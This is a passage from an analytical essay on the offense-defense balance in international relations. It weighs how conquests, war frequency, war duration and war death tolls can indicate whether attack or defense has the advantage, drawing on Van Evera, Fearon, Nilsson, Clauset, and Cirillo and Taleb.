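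RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine an outlier because Russia tried to take an entire country. The Correlates of War list stops in 2018, so it leaves out both this invasion and Azerbaijan's capture in 2020 and 2023 of Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-held region within Azerbaijan's borders.

### Why large conquests became rare

Large conquests became rarer over the 20th century, as would be expected if defense had grown stronger. At least four other explanations also predict this decline. The explanations differ in which conquests should have stopped and which should have continued.

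| Explanation | Large conquests should stop | Still to be expected |
|---|---|---|
| A norm against conquest | between recognized states | invasions that replace governments but keep borders |
| Nuclear weapons | against nuclear-armed states and their allies | large conquests of other states |
| Nationalism | where the population would resist | seizures of nearly empty land |
| Falling value of land | where wealth depends on skills and trade | seizures of oil fields, or of land with symbolic value |
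| Stronger defense | between states of similar strength | conquests of weak states by strong ones |

In 2001 the political scientist Mark Zacher made the main case that there is a norm against using force to alter the borders between states. He carried out something close to Wright's audit. Before 1945, about 80 percent of wars over territory ended with land changing hands. Of the 40 such wars from 1946 to 2000, only about 30 percent did. The earlier share had been roughly constant since 1648, through the siege wars of the 18th century, Napoleon's campaigns and the First World War. If historians are right that the offense-defense balance moved during those centuries, this indicator did not change with it. That makes a military explanation for the sudden drop after 1945 less convincing, though nuclear weapons appeared at the same time.

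The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan also support the norm against annexation as the explanation. Defense was not strong enough to stop the United States from occupying both countries, but the United States had no wish to annex them. Iraq conquered Kuwait in about two days in 1990, but an American-led coalition reversed the conquest, partly to uphold the norm. In these cases the stronger side could conquer easily, and politics determined who kept the land.

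Another test of the norm against conquest is to look at places it doesn't protect. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) evaluates the claim that the norm made states less likely to die after 1945. The book it belongs to also studies "territorial contenders", which control territory without recognition as sovereign states. If the norm matters, governments should still be able to conquer breakaway regions inside their own borders, and they have done so repeatedly. Nigeria defeated Biafra in 1970, Sri Lanka destroyed the Tamil Tigers' self-governing area in 2009, and Azerbaijan took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh in about a day in 2023. All three governments were much stronger than their opponents by the end, so these wars don't show how equals would have fared.

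Altman doubts that a norm against taking land restrains states. If it did, small seizures should have declined along with large ones, but seizures of thinly populated, undefended places have not. He concludes that the danger of starting a war restrains states, and that conquest changed because war declined rather than the other way round. Supporters of the norm could answer that other states punish only large violations, and that governments taking small areas usually insist the land was already theirs, as Argentina did with the Falklands. A government that makes such a claim at least professes to accept the rule.

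The norm against conquest also has a history before 1945. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, studied restraint from conquest among 19th-century empires, and several Latin American states agreed in the same century to keep their old colonial borders. If restraint was already common then, contrasting a lawless 19th century with a lawful postwar world is too simple, and 1945 is a poor date for a before-and-after comparison.

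Nuclear weapons explain some of the pattern well. Nobody has tried to conquer the whole of a nuclear-armed state, while Argentina in 1982 and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999 both seized small areas from one. But large conquests have also been rare since decolonization in Africa, where most states had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally committed to defending them. Whether the nuclear effect counts as part of the offense-defense balance depends on how that balance is defined.

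Nationalism could explain why states prefer to seize places with few inhabitants, since an occupier there has little resistance to fear. But seizing such places is also less likely to cause a war, which is Altman's explanation, and we can't tell from the choice of target alone which consideration mattered more. Glaser and Kaufmann would count a rise in popular resistance as a real shift toward defense, but it would be a confounder for a forecaster interested only in technology.

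Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, found that the material or ethnic value of disputed land mostly fails to explain attempts at conquest since 1945. States often seize territory to be seen seizing it, and officers may have career reasons to push for this. This result is what we should expect if land has lost its value, although it seems to be direct evidence against that idea. If land became less profitable, governments would give up the conquests they wanted for profit, and most of the remaining attempts would have other motives. Because the finding covers only attempts that happened, a researcher testing the theory would also need to examine disputes in which valuable land was available and nobody tried to take it.

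The best evidence for a stronger defense comes from wars between roughly equal states. Iran and Iraq fought from 1980 to 1988 and finished with almost the same border, and Ethiopia and Eritrea lost tens of thousands of soldiers between 1998 and 2000 over small changes in the front. But large conquests were still possible with modern weapons. Israel captured an area more than three times its own size in six days in 1967, and North Vietnam conquered all of South Vietnam in under two months in 1975. Skill, morale and foreign support differed so much between these wars that a handful of cases can't show whether technology favored offense or defense.

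A record of every serious attempt at conquest, including failures, and of the relative strength of the two sides would help distinguish stronger defense from a stronger norm against conquest. If defense became stronger, attackers of a given relative strength should fail more often. If the norm became stronger, they should attack less often, and other states should refuse to recognize their gains. The selection effect weakens this test, though, because states that expect to fail may not attack, which can hide a change in how often attackers fail.

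The end of the war in Ukraine may provide a cleaner test of whether the norm against conquest restrains states. RealClearWorld warns that other powers may be tempted to follow Russia if it keeps the land it took, particularly if other states recognize the transfer. If they do recognize it, and several states then attempt large conquests with much the same weapons as before, that would be good evidence that the norm had been holding them back. If such attempts do not become more common, the norm was probably less important than its supporters think, though a few quiet years would not settle the question.

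### What the measure can predict

Levy pointed out that it is circular to judge that offense had the advantage because attackers took a lot of land, and then to use that judgment to explain how much they took. The average share of land that changed hands can still legitimately be used to predict how often wars occur, because the number of wars does not enter into it.

A forecaster can also use the results of past wars to predict the results of future ones. This avoids circular reasoning because the data come from different wars, but it works only while conditions stay the same, and it would have failed in 1914.

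The prediction Levy allows is a weak test of the offense-defense balance, because a norm against conquest could also reduce both the number of wars and the land taken in each. Suppose that in the 50 years before the norm there are 20 wars and losers give up 15 percent of their territory on average, and that in the 50 years after it there are 8 wars and losers give up 3 percent. Both figures fall, as they would if a stronger defense had made war less attractive, even though weapons played no part. Scholars also disagree about which direction to predict. Van Evera expects more wars when conquest is easy, while Fearon argues that leaders may hesitate when defeat could mean losing the whole country.

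## How often wars start and how long they last

Van Evera and Fearon disagree about whether easy conquest makes war more or less common, so an increase in the number of wars could indicate a shift toward either offense or defense.

Most writers on the subject agree with Van Evera. The Belfer Center's *Offense, Defense, and War*, an anthology of the debate, gives the standard hypothesis that war is more likely when offense has the advantage. A researcher who infers the balance from the number of wars assumes this hypothesis is true, so can't use the same wars to test it.

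### Why easy conquest might cause wars

Van Evera gives ten reasons to expect more war when conquest is easy. States attack more often, both because victory looks easy and because their own borders look unsafe. They resist their neighbors' gains more fiercely, because a small conquest can help a neighbor make a larger one. They gain more by striking first, and a declining state has more reason to fight before it gets weaker. They use more faits accomplis, negotiate less, keep more secrets and build arms faster. They also buy offensive forces and support reckless allies, which makes conquest easier still.

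States have more incentive to strike first when conquest requires a smaller advantage in forces. Suppose a surprise attack would turn a state's two-to-one disadvantage into a two-to-one advantage. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to conquer the defender, the surprise attack gains little. If it needs only 1.5 times, the surprise attack makes conquest possible, and the other state has the same reason to attack first.

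Van Evera accepts that one effect of strong offense makes war less likely. Peaceful states help an aggressor's victims more readily, because each knows it could be next. He thinks the other effects outweigh this one, but he does not estimate the size of any of them.

Wars can also become more common without any change in the balance. Fearon gives the example of better medicine, which makes war less harmful to attackers and defenders alike. The balance can also shift toward offense while war becomes less attractive. If battles do more damage to the surrounding towns and farms, each side has more to gain from fighting on the enemy's land instead of its own, but both have more reason to avoid war.

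In the 17th century, a ruler could also save money on his army by sending it abroad, where it could live largely by plunder. Shortly before his 1667 war with Spain, Louis XIV remarked that sending his army into Spanish territory would be more convenient than feeding it at his subjects' expense. The saving made attack more attractive without making Spanish fortresses any easier to take.

Researchers must also decide how to adjust for the number of states. A world of 60 states has 1,770 possible pairs, while a world of 190 has 17,955. If the number of wars a year stayed the same, the risk for each pair would fall tenfold. But most of the added pairs are too far apart to fight. Of the 67 wars between states since 1815 in the data Fearon used, 59 were between neighbors or states separated by less than 150 miles of water.

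Fearon counts this pattern as support for the standard hypothesis because distance makes attack harder. But neighbors also have more to quarrel about, so distance probably explains only part of the pattern.

### Van Evera's test

Van Evera tested the hypothesis on Europe, ancient China and the United States. For each period in Europe, he judged whether military factors and diplomacy favored offense or defense, combined these judgments into an overall balance, and compared that balance with the amount of war among the great powers. Diplomacy favored offense when a victim could expect little help from allies or neutral states.

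| Years | Military factors | Diplomacy | Overall balance | Overall balance as leaders saw it | Great power war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defense | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Offense | Medium | Offense | Offense | High |
| 1816–56 | Defense | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |
| 1856–71 | Medium | Offense | Offense | Offense | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defense | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |
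| 1890–1918 | Defense | Offense | Defense | Offense | High |
| 1919–45 | Offense | Offense | Offense | Offense | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defense | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |

He concluded that war followed the actual balance loosely and beliefs about it very tightly. Leaders' beliefs match the amount of war in every row except 1856–71, when they thought offense had the advantage but the amount of great power war was only medium. But the actual and perceived balance differ only in the 1890–1918 row, so his claim that beliefs predict war better than the actual balance does depends entirely on that row. That period includes the First World War, which Fearon describes as both the main source of the theory and the main case its supporters use to test it.

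With only eight rows, moving one period boundary can also noticeably change the result. A separate row for 1890 to 1913 would combine a belief in offense with little war. But splitting the interwar row would help Van Evera, because he thinks defense had the military advantage until German armored doctrine matured in the late 1930s, shortly before war began in 1939.

The codes are Van Evera's own estimates, and he made them knowing when the wars had occurred. He gave each factor roughly the weight it receives in standard histories. He called the data sketchy but argued that they supported the theory so clearly that only very different data would reverse the result.

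Van Evera's 1984 dissertation contained an earlier version of this test, and Fearon objected that it relied almost entirely on diplomacy. It explained the 19th century by whether Britain was willing to oppose aggressors before 1870, and by Bismarck's alliances afterwards. In the 1998 table, the military column alone fits the wars almost as well as the overall balance does, but Van Evera still attributes the main changes mostly to diplomacy.

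By his account, mass armies helped attackers between 1856 and 1871, while railroads and better rifles helped defenders. The larger change was that Britain and Russia stood aside, which let Prussia fight Denmark, Austria and France one at a time. The military column moves back to defense in 1871, but he names no new weapon or doctrine from around that year that would explain the change. If Fearon is right that small standing armies favored attack after 1815, the 1816–56 row would also change from defense to offense, although those years were mostly peaceful.

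The complaint that Van Evera's prediction is nearly true by definition applies especially to diplomacy, since governments often form defensive alliances because they are content and want to avoid war. Counting diplomacy can also hide the effect of weapons. If leaders feared a new offensive weapon and formed strong alliances in response, peace would follow, and a researcher using Van Evera's method could code the period as defensive. The reverse may have happened in the 1930s, when other countries responded weakly to Germany.

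The military column is the relevant one for a forecaster interested in technology. Defense has the advantage in five of its eight rows, and great power war was low in three of those five, medium in one and high in one. That fits the hypothesis moderately well if the disputed 19th-century codes are right.

Van Evera's other cases provide weaker evidence. He argued that mass infantry, conscription and better siege engines strengthened offense in China between 722 and 221 BCE. Early wars followed rules against harming the wounded or ambushing armies, while later wars were nearly constant and killed hundreds of thousands. The number of states fell from about 200 to seven and finally to one. Seven states form only 21 pairs, compared with 19,900 for 200 states, so nearly constant war among the seven meant a huge increase in war per pair. But Van Evera also cites the disappearance of states as evidence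 that offense had grown stronger, which makes the argument partly circular. He considers the China case a weak test because too little is known about ancient Chinese politics to rule out other causes.

The United States, protected by two oceans, fought other great powers three times in about two centuries, in 1812, 1917 and 1941. By one count, Britain, France, Russia and Prussia or Germany averaged five such wars. The difference is in the direction offense-defense theory predicts, but it is small, and a state far from other great powers would have fewer disputes with them anyway.

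### Great power wars since 1648

Fearon presented his alternative at a 1995 conference and revised it in 1997 but never published it. He inferred that defense had the advantage when wars between roughly equal opponents were long and indecisive, and that offense did when they were short and ended in decisive battles.

He compared 1648–1789 with 1815–1913, using Levy's data on wars involving the great powers. He left out the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars and the First World War, which he used as boundaries, but assigning them to the neighboring periods made little difference to the pattern.

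| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power | 32 (0.22 a year) | 18 (0.18 a year) |
| Great power wars | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |
| Median length, wars involving a great power | 4 years | 0.8 years |
| Median length, great power wars | 6 years | 0.4 years |
| Average battle deaths, wars involving a great power | 152,070 | 38,620 |
| Average battle deaths per country per year of fighting, same wars | 5,951 | 34,207 |

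The four later great power wars were the Crimean War, the Italian war of 1859, and Prussia's wars against Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. Counting Japan as a great power in 1905 would add a fifth. If wars had started independently and at the same true rate in both periods, the chance of four or fewer in the later period would have been about 1 percent, so the decline probably wasn't luck.

By Fearon's method, defense was stronger in the earlier period and offense in the later one. Historians who stress the sieges of the 17th and 18th centuries agree with him about the earlier period. Wars between great powers were therefore less common when offense was stronger, which is the opposite of what the standard hypothesis predicts. Fearon remarked that if the 19th century had been full of short, decisive wars, supporters of the theory would have counted that as striking confirmation.

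The rate of killing also fits Van Evera's coding. He predicted that wars would kill people faster when offense was strong, and the average rate rose almost sixfold. The median rose much less, from 3,313 to 5,527 deaths per country per year, so a few very intense wars account for most of the increase in the average.

Wars involving a great power started about as often in the later period as in the earlier one, but wars between great powers became much less frequent. Subtracting the second group from the first leaves 12 wars against weaker opponents in the earlier period and 14 in the later one. Because the later period was shorter, their rate rose from about 0.08 to 0.14 a year. The numbers are too small to be sure of the increase, but they don't show the steep decline seen in wars between great powers.

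Great powers have also fought each other less since 1945, which would support the standard hypothesis if nuclear weapons strengthened defense. But Fearon points out that great power wars had been declining since 1495, and that the years 1815–53 and 1871–1914 also passed without a serious one. The length of the nuclear peace also depends on what counts as a great power war. Levy's data include the Korean War, in which the United States fought China.

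### Bargaining and the risk of losing everything

Fearon used bargaining to explain why stronger offense might reduce war. War destroys lives and resources, so there are normally some agreements that both sides would prefer to fighting. He called this set of agreements the bargaining range and conjectured that war is less likely when the range is wide, because negotiators have more room for error.

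Each end of the range depends on what one side expects from attacking. A state can choose to attack but can't force its opponent to attack it, so peace holds only if the settlement is at least as good for each state as starting a war. A change in the balance of power moves the range in favor of the side that gains power, but doesn't necessarily narrow it. When war becomes less costly, the range narrows because both sides become more willing to attack.

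The range also depends on how much the possible outcomes of a war vary. Fearon supposed that two states are dividing a region, and that the value a state puts on controlling a share *x* of it is:

u(x) = √x

With this formula, additional territory is worth most to a state that has little. Going from nothing to a quarter of the region adds 0.5 to the state's utility, while going from three-quarters to all of it adds only about 0.13. The state is therefore risk averse, so it prefers a guaranteed share to a gamble with the same average result.

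First suppose war is always decisive, and each side is equally likely to take everything or lose everything. The expected utility of war is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. A certain share of 0.25 has the same utility, since √0.25 = 0.5, so each state prefers any settlement that gives it more than a quarter of the region. The bargaining range, measured by one state's share, is (0.25, 0.75).

Now suppose that total victory, total defeat and a stalemate that leaves each side with half the region are equally likely. The expected utility of war rises to (1 + √0.5 + 0)/3, or about 0.57, which equals the utility of a guaranteed share of about 0.32. The range of settlements acceptable to both sides therefore shrinks to (.32, .68). It shrinks because war is less risky, even though a state still ends up with half the region on average.

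Fearon argued that mass armies, better roads and railroads moved Europe from wars that often ended in stalemate toward wars that either side might lose completely. He accepted that the same changes could make striking first more attractive, which would again narrow the range of settlements both sides prefer to war. His example leaves out this first-strike advantage. If whichever side attacks first in a decisive war has a 60 percent chance of taking everything, attacking is worth as much to it as a guaranteed share of 0.6², or 0.36. The range becomes (.36, .64), which is narrower than in the world of stalemates.

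The incentive to attack and the fear of total defeat cancel out when the attacker's chance of winning is about 57 percent. Above that, the incentive is stronger, and Van Evera's prediction is right even in Fearon's model. The exact figure depends on how risk averse states are. Some governments may not be risk averse at all, and a leader who likes risk could even prefer a decisive war. Without measuring both the first-move advantage and attitudes to risk, we can't tell whether a shift toward offense should raise or lower the number of wars.

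Fearon had some evidence that leaders faced more danger from war after Napoleon. Between 1648 and the French Revolution, no great power's monarch lost the throne because of a war. He cites a study by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and two colleagues, which found that 18.8 percent of governments that fought a war between 1815 and 1975 fell violently during it or within three years of its end. This was about twice the rate for a random sample of states at peace. The rate was 29.5 percent for governments that lost a war, and 44 percent for those that lost a war they had started.

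Great powers also seem to have become more careful about which wars they started. States that started wars won 53 percent of the time in the 18th century, 74 percent in the 19th and 67 percent in the 20th. If defeat became more dangerous, leaders would probably want better odds before attacking.

Political change also contributed to the greater danger. After the Revolution, a ruler had to justify a war to the public as well as to God, and a costly defeat could bring demands for reform. The treaties of 1815 also settled many of the disputes that had caused earlier wars. Fearon's explanation combined the military change with the change in political legitimacy, and he thought other causes of war generally mattered more than conventional weapons.

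Van Evera replied that Fearon's logic seemed sound but that there are very few historical examples of policymakers arguing for caution because offense was strong. The objection is serious because the theory is about what leaders feared. But rulers don't always explain their caution, and the wars they avoided leave fewer records than the wars they fought.

Van Evera and Fearon also draw opposite conclusions from the history of individual countries. Van Evera notes that Prussia and later Germany, with exposed borders and weak neighbors to attack, started the most major wars. Fearon notes that France fought 22 wars after 1815 and Britain and Russia 19 each, while Germany fought fewer than half as many as any of them. Many of the French, British and Russian wars took place at the edges of their empires, where defeat did not threaten the capital. Germany's record supports the standard hypothesis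 if major European wars are what matters, but if small wars count equally, Britain's record supports Fearon.

### Statistical tests of war frequency

Later researchers tried to avoid relying on a few long periods. Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, tested whether changes in the balance predicted the number of wars and militarized disputes in the international system. Militarized disputes include threats and displays of force as well as fighting, and they are much more common than wars, so they provide more data for a statistical model. The results cast doubt on offense-defense theory, while rival theories of war had important explanatory power.

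This is better evidence than Van Evera's table against the claim that the balance is a "master key" to war and peace. It does less to show that the balance has no effect, because coding errors make real effects look smaller. Suppose wars start at a rate of 0.20 a year when offense has the advantage and 0.10 when defense does, and the two kinds of year are equally common. If researchers mislabel 30 percent of each, the apparent rates are 0.17 and 0.13, so the difference shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04. Historians disagree about whether offense or defense had the advantage in more than half the years from 1495 to 1945.

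A test of the whole system can also miss effects that cancel out. The same weapon might make two exposed neighbors more likely to fight and two other states more cautious. The total number of wars might then stay the same.

Adams's study of the great powers since 1800 was more favorable to the theory, finding that attack and conquest were more common when offense had the advantage. She treated deterrence as a third category alongside offense and defense, which makes the test more informative because the peace after 1945 could otherwise make conventional defense look like a stronger cause of peace than it was. But her results, much like Van Evera's, depend on how a small number of eras were coded.

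Structural estimation would infer the balance from disputes instead of coding it in advance. A researcher writes down a model of how states choose between settling and fighting, with the balance as an unknown number, then finds the value that best fits the disputes that occurred. This method can use disputes that ended peacefully, which a list of wars leaves out. But the estimate is only as reliable as the model. If great power wars became rarer, the estimate could shift toward stronger defense under a model built on Van Evera's theory, but toward stronger offense under one built on Fearon's.

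War frequency is a poor indicator of the offense-defense balance. Scholars disagree about whether a shift toward offense should make wars more or less frequent, and the largest well-documented decline came after 1815, when most historians of Napoleon's wars think attack had become easier. War frequency may still be useful for forecasting war itself, since that doesn't require knowing how the balance changed.

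### What determines how long wars last

War duration has one clear advantage over frequency as an indicator of the offense-defense balance, because Jervis, Van Evera and Fearon all expect wars to be shorter when offense is strong. Wars are also quick in Trager's model when offense has a large advantage. A researcher who measures the balance by duration can therefore test whether it predicts the number of wars, as Fearon did, without assuming the answer.

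In *Offense–Defense Balance, War Duration, and the Security Dilemma*, Nilsson (2012) tested whether wars between states from 1817 to 1992 were shorter when offense had the advantage, and found that they were not. His thesis, *War and Unreason* (2010), had also found no association between several measures of the balance and war duration.

The thesis used hazard models, which estimate the chance that an ongoing war will end in the next interval. If that chance is 10 percent every month, wars last ten months on average. If offensive weapons raised it to 20 percent, the average would fall to five months. Nilsson found no such difference between periods when attack was supposed to be easy and those when it was supposed to be hard.

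The relative size of the armies mattered more. In an interview for Miller-McCune's *Better Weapons Don't Make for Shorter Wars*, Nilsson said that wars are clearly shorter when one side has more troops. Tanks and attack aircraft rarely let a state overrun an opponent of similar size, because terrain, weather and poor training limit what they can do. Most wars end through negotiation, and their length depends on how soon both sides accept what the fighting has shown about their strength.

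Governments can be slow to accept that they are unlikely to win. By mid-1982, Iran had recovered most of the territory Iraq had taken, but it fought for six more years before agreeing to a ceasefire. Nilsson attributes this partly to the belief that religious fervor could make up for military weaknesses. A side that expects its offensive power to grow may also refuse terms that match its present position. New offensive weapons could therefore prolong a war by leading both governments to expect a victory that doesn't come.

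Even if offense does not shorten wars, it may give states a reason to start them by making victory more likely. A government might accept a two-year war if its chance of winning rose from 40 to 70 percent, even if the expected length stayed the same. Nilsson argued that if offense does not shorten wars, states have less reason to start them when it is strong, but his result weakens only the argument that offense encourages war by making victory quicker.

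Nilsson's finding does not directly contradict Fearon's, because the large change in Fearon's data came between the 18th and 19th centuries and Nilsson's data begin in 1817. The offense-defense balance may have affected the length of wars between those two centuries, but then varied too little, or been coded too poorly, for a model to detect its effect. Still, a forecaster would use war duration to detect changes in the balance within the modern period, where Nilsson found no relationship between the two.

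Fearon's own evidence suggests another reason for the shorter wars of the 19th century. If states attacked only when they had better odds, more wars would have been between unequal opponents, and those end sooner. Suppose wars between equals last four years and wars between unequal opponents last one. If the share of wars between equals falls from 60 percent to 40 percent, the median length falls from four years to one, although neither kind of war has become shorter.

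Fearon's method is meant to compare opponents of similar strength, but the figures for wars involving a great power include many weaker states. Wars between great powers are better matched, and their median length fell even further, from six years to about five months. But only four of them occurred after 1815, and two of those were the Prussian victories of 1866 and 1870. If these victories reflected Prussia's head start with railroads, as Fearon's own argument implies, they are weak evidence that attack had become easier in general.

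Politics shortened the 1866 war as well. Van Evera notes that Bismarck stopped partly because he feared that France or Russia would intervene if Prussia fought too long or conquered too much. Wars may also last longer on average when there are more major centers of power. Nilsson (2021) found initial support for this in *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited*, which compared five measures of how power was distributed among states.

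The end date of a war can be uncertain. Iraq's government fell quickly in 2003, but fighting against insurgents continued for years. A researcher who stops at the fall of the government would record a quick victory, while one who includes the insurgency would record a long war. The first end date reflects how hard it was to defeat the Iraqi army, and the second reflects how hard it was to control the country afterwards.

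Duration is still the better of the two indicators, especially for detecting a large change over a century in wars between similar opponents. It would be more useful if researchers measured the time to the decisive battle separately from the time to a peace agreement, and compared wars with similar force ratios and numbers of participants. But there are few such wars, and a forecaster has to wait for them to end. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, for example, was still going on at the end of 2025, after almost four years, so an average of completed wars would leave it out.

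## War deaths

A war's duration accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation in deaths between conflicts, according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025). For example, by 2008 Ethiopia's government had been fighting the Oromo Liberation Front for 25 years, with about 650 deaths, while the Chinese civil war killed more than a million people in battle between 1946 and 1949.

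Most very deadly wars became so by escalating. A war that kills 5,000 people a year for three years kills 15,000, while one whose deaths start at 5,000 and triple each year kills 65,000. Politics can change a war's death rate as easily as weapons can. The war in Afghanistan killed around 30,000 people a year while Soviet troops were fighting there and the United States was arming the rebels, and around 5,000 a year after the Soviet Union withdrew. We can't tell from that drop whether attacking had become easier or harder.

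### Four kinds of death rate

Writers use "fatality rate" for at least four quantities, and the rank of a war depends on which one they choose:

- Deaths per war give its total size. The Second World War is the largest on record.
- Deaths per head of the states at war give the burden on those societies. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller ranked the Second World War below the Paraguayan War of 1864–70, the Chaco War of the 1930s and the Iran-Iraq War.
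- Deaths per head of world population give the risk to an average person. The psychologist Steven Pinker ranked the Second World War only ninth in history on this measure.
- Deaths per year of fighting give the intensity. The Korean War killed soldiers faster than the Vietnam War, which killed about 50 percent more in total.

These rates can also move in opposite directions. In Fearon's figures, deaths per war fell after 1815 while deaths per year of fighting rose.

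Maxwell Tabarrok, who has argued that the offense-defense balance rarely changes, relied on deaths per head of world population. Dividing by world population tends to produce a decline because the population has grown. A war that killed a million people in 1800 killed about one person in 1,000, but it would kill about one in 8,000 today. Clauset (2019) objects in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* that this treats everyone on earth as contributing equally to every war, as if doubling Canada's population should make a war in Yemen worse. Using raw totals instead creates the opposite bias, because, as Cirillo and Taleb point out in *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, total deaths would rise with the population even if each person's risk stayed constant.

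### Deadlier weapons and faster victories

None of these rates isolates the offense-defense balance. Suppose two equal states fight for ten months, each loses 2,000 soldiers a month, and the attacker has a 40 percent chance of winning. The table compares this war with two others, each fought with a different new weapon.

| | Attacker's chance | Length | Deaths per war | Deaths per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
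| Original weapons | 40% | 10 months | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Weapon that doubles both sides' losses | 40% | 10 months | 80,000 | 8,000 |
| Weapon that lets attackers win quickly | 70% | 2 months | 8,000 | 4,000 |

A weapon could double both deaths per war and deaths per month without making attack any easier. Another could help attackers win in a fifth of the time, which would cut deaths per war by 80 percent if deaths per month stayed the same. If quick victories then tempted states into five times as many wars, total deaths would not change, despite a large shift toward offense.

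### How reliable the figures are

Long-run comparisons depend on catalogs that historians compiled from very uneven records. Peter Brecke's Conflict Catalog lists about 3,700 conflicts since 1400, many without a death toll. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts since the year 1 with more than 3,000 victims. Cirillo and Taleb are sure that their list omits many wars, including every war among native peoples in the Americas before Europeans arrived.

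Recorded war death tolls are often little better than guesses. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 million to 36 million, with a middle estimate of 13 million. Scholars long based such figures on a drop in the tax census, which may partly reflect a loss of tax collectors. Cirillo and Taleb think the true number could be a tenth as large. Scaled to the world population of 2015, 13 million deaths become about 390 million, more than the Second World War's 228 million. A toll of 1.3 million becomes 39 million, about a sixth of the Second World War's.

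Historians also decide what counts as one war. Pinker treated the Mongol invasions, which lasted more than a century, as a single event, but other authors divide them into between 12 and 55 conflicts. Counting them as one war makes medieval wars look larger relative to modern ones. Cirillo and Taleb split long conflicts into pieces of at most 25 years, and admit that the cutoff is arbitrary.

The Correlates of War data are better but cover less. Clauset used the 95 wars between states that they list from 1823 to 2003. The data include only battle deaths, with a median of 7,900 per war and a total of 16.6 million for the Second World War. Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimate for the Second World War, which includes civilians, is 73 million.

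For recent years, most researchers use the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP). Organized violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, including at least 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine (UCDP 2026). *Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2026) divides the total into about 153,000 battle deaths in conflicts involving a state, 76,500 deaths from one-sided attacks on civilians, and 14,500 from fighting between non-state groups. The past five years had more battle deaths in state conflicts than the previous twenty.

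Even the recent counts are uncertain. *Organized violence 1989–2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims* (Davies, Pettersson and colleagues, 2025) describes how hard it is to tell civilians from combatants, especially when armies shell or bomb cities. The health research institute IHME estimated war deaths from household surveys that asked people what had happened to their siblings. Its results cast doubt on the steady decline since the mid-20th century that appears in counts based on media reports.

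The latest increase also has little to do with how easy it is to attack an army. Deaths rose by about 85,000 in a year, from the almost 160,000 that Davies and colleagues counted in 2024. Attacks on civilians account for roughly 62,000 of the increase, mostly in Sudan, where a paramilitary force captured the city of El Fasher and massacred people there.

### The dispute over the Long Peace

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker argued that violence of most kinds has declined. For war, his best-known evidence is the Long Peace, the near absence of wars between great powers or between developed countries since 1945. Critics reply that wars vary so much in size that a few decades of relative peace are weak evidence of a decline.

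War deaths vary so much because the distribution of war sizes has a heavy tail, meaning that extremely large wars are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Clauset illustrates this by imagining that Americans' heights varied as war sizes do, with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimeters tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Similarly, the world could go through many small wars without anyone learning much about when the next very large one would occur.

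For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, Clauset estimated that the probability of a war of size *x* is proportional to:

x^(−1.53)

The chance that a war reaches at least size *x* falls in proportion to x^(−0.53), so wars at least ten times as large are only about 3.4 times as rare. With an exponent this low, the theoretical average size is infinite, and the average of any real list of wars jumps whenever a far larger war is added.

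Of course, no war can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb dealt with this limit by transforming each death toll *Y*, using the smallest possible toll *L* and the world population *H*:

φ(Y) = L − H log((H − Y)/(H − L))

Cirillo and Taleb's transformation leaves the death tolls of ordinary wars almost unchanged but increases them without limit as they approach the world population. With 7.2 billion people, a war that killed 10 million still counts as about 10 million, while one that killed 90 percent of humanity counts as 16.6 billion. They fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to the transformed data and converted the result back. The estimated true average was at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded wars, because a limited record will probably miss the worst wars that could happen. They found no trend in the timing of large wars over the last 500 years.

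Clauset's *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) tested the Long Peace more directly. He defined large wars as the top quarter of his list by battle deaths, those with at least 26,625. Nineteen began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, compared with five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

Clauset then simulated many alternative histories. In each one, the wars kept their real starting dates but their sizes were drawn at random from the historical list, so the underlying risk never changed. In 62 percent of these histories, some period of 64 years had no more than five large wars. He concluded that the postwar pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend. The war in Ukraine has already killed several times as many people as his threshold for a large war requires, but even if no large war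 had started after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

A defender of the Long Peace could object to asking about *any* 64 years, because nuclear weapons gave us a reason to expect a change in 1945 in particular. At the average rate in Clauset's data, 24 large wars in 181 years, we would expect about 8.5 in 64 years. If wars start independently, the chance of five or fewer is about 15 percent, which is much less than 62 percent but not low enough to rule out luck.

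Failing to rule out luck does not show that nothing changed. Clauset accepts that the risk may have fallen, and claims only that a dramatic fall is unlikely. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to earlier criticism by Taleb, Pinker makes a good case that we should look at more than the gaps between wars. Developed countries have also cut conscription and military spending relative to their economies, and have stopped planning wars against one another. He adds that he never called the peace permanent.

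Braumoeller sided with the critics in *Only the Dead* (2019), arguing that war shows no long-term decline by any measure. In an interview for Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, he noted that large empires have broken up into many smaller, weaker states that are often farther apart and have fewer opportunities to fight. He also stressed that a small war can easily escalate.

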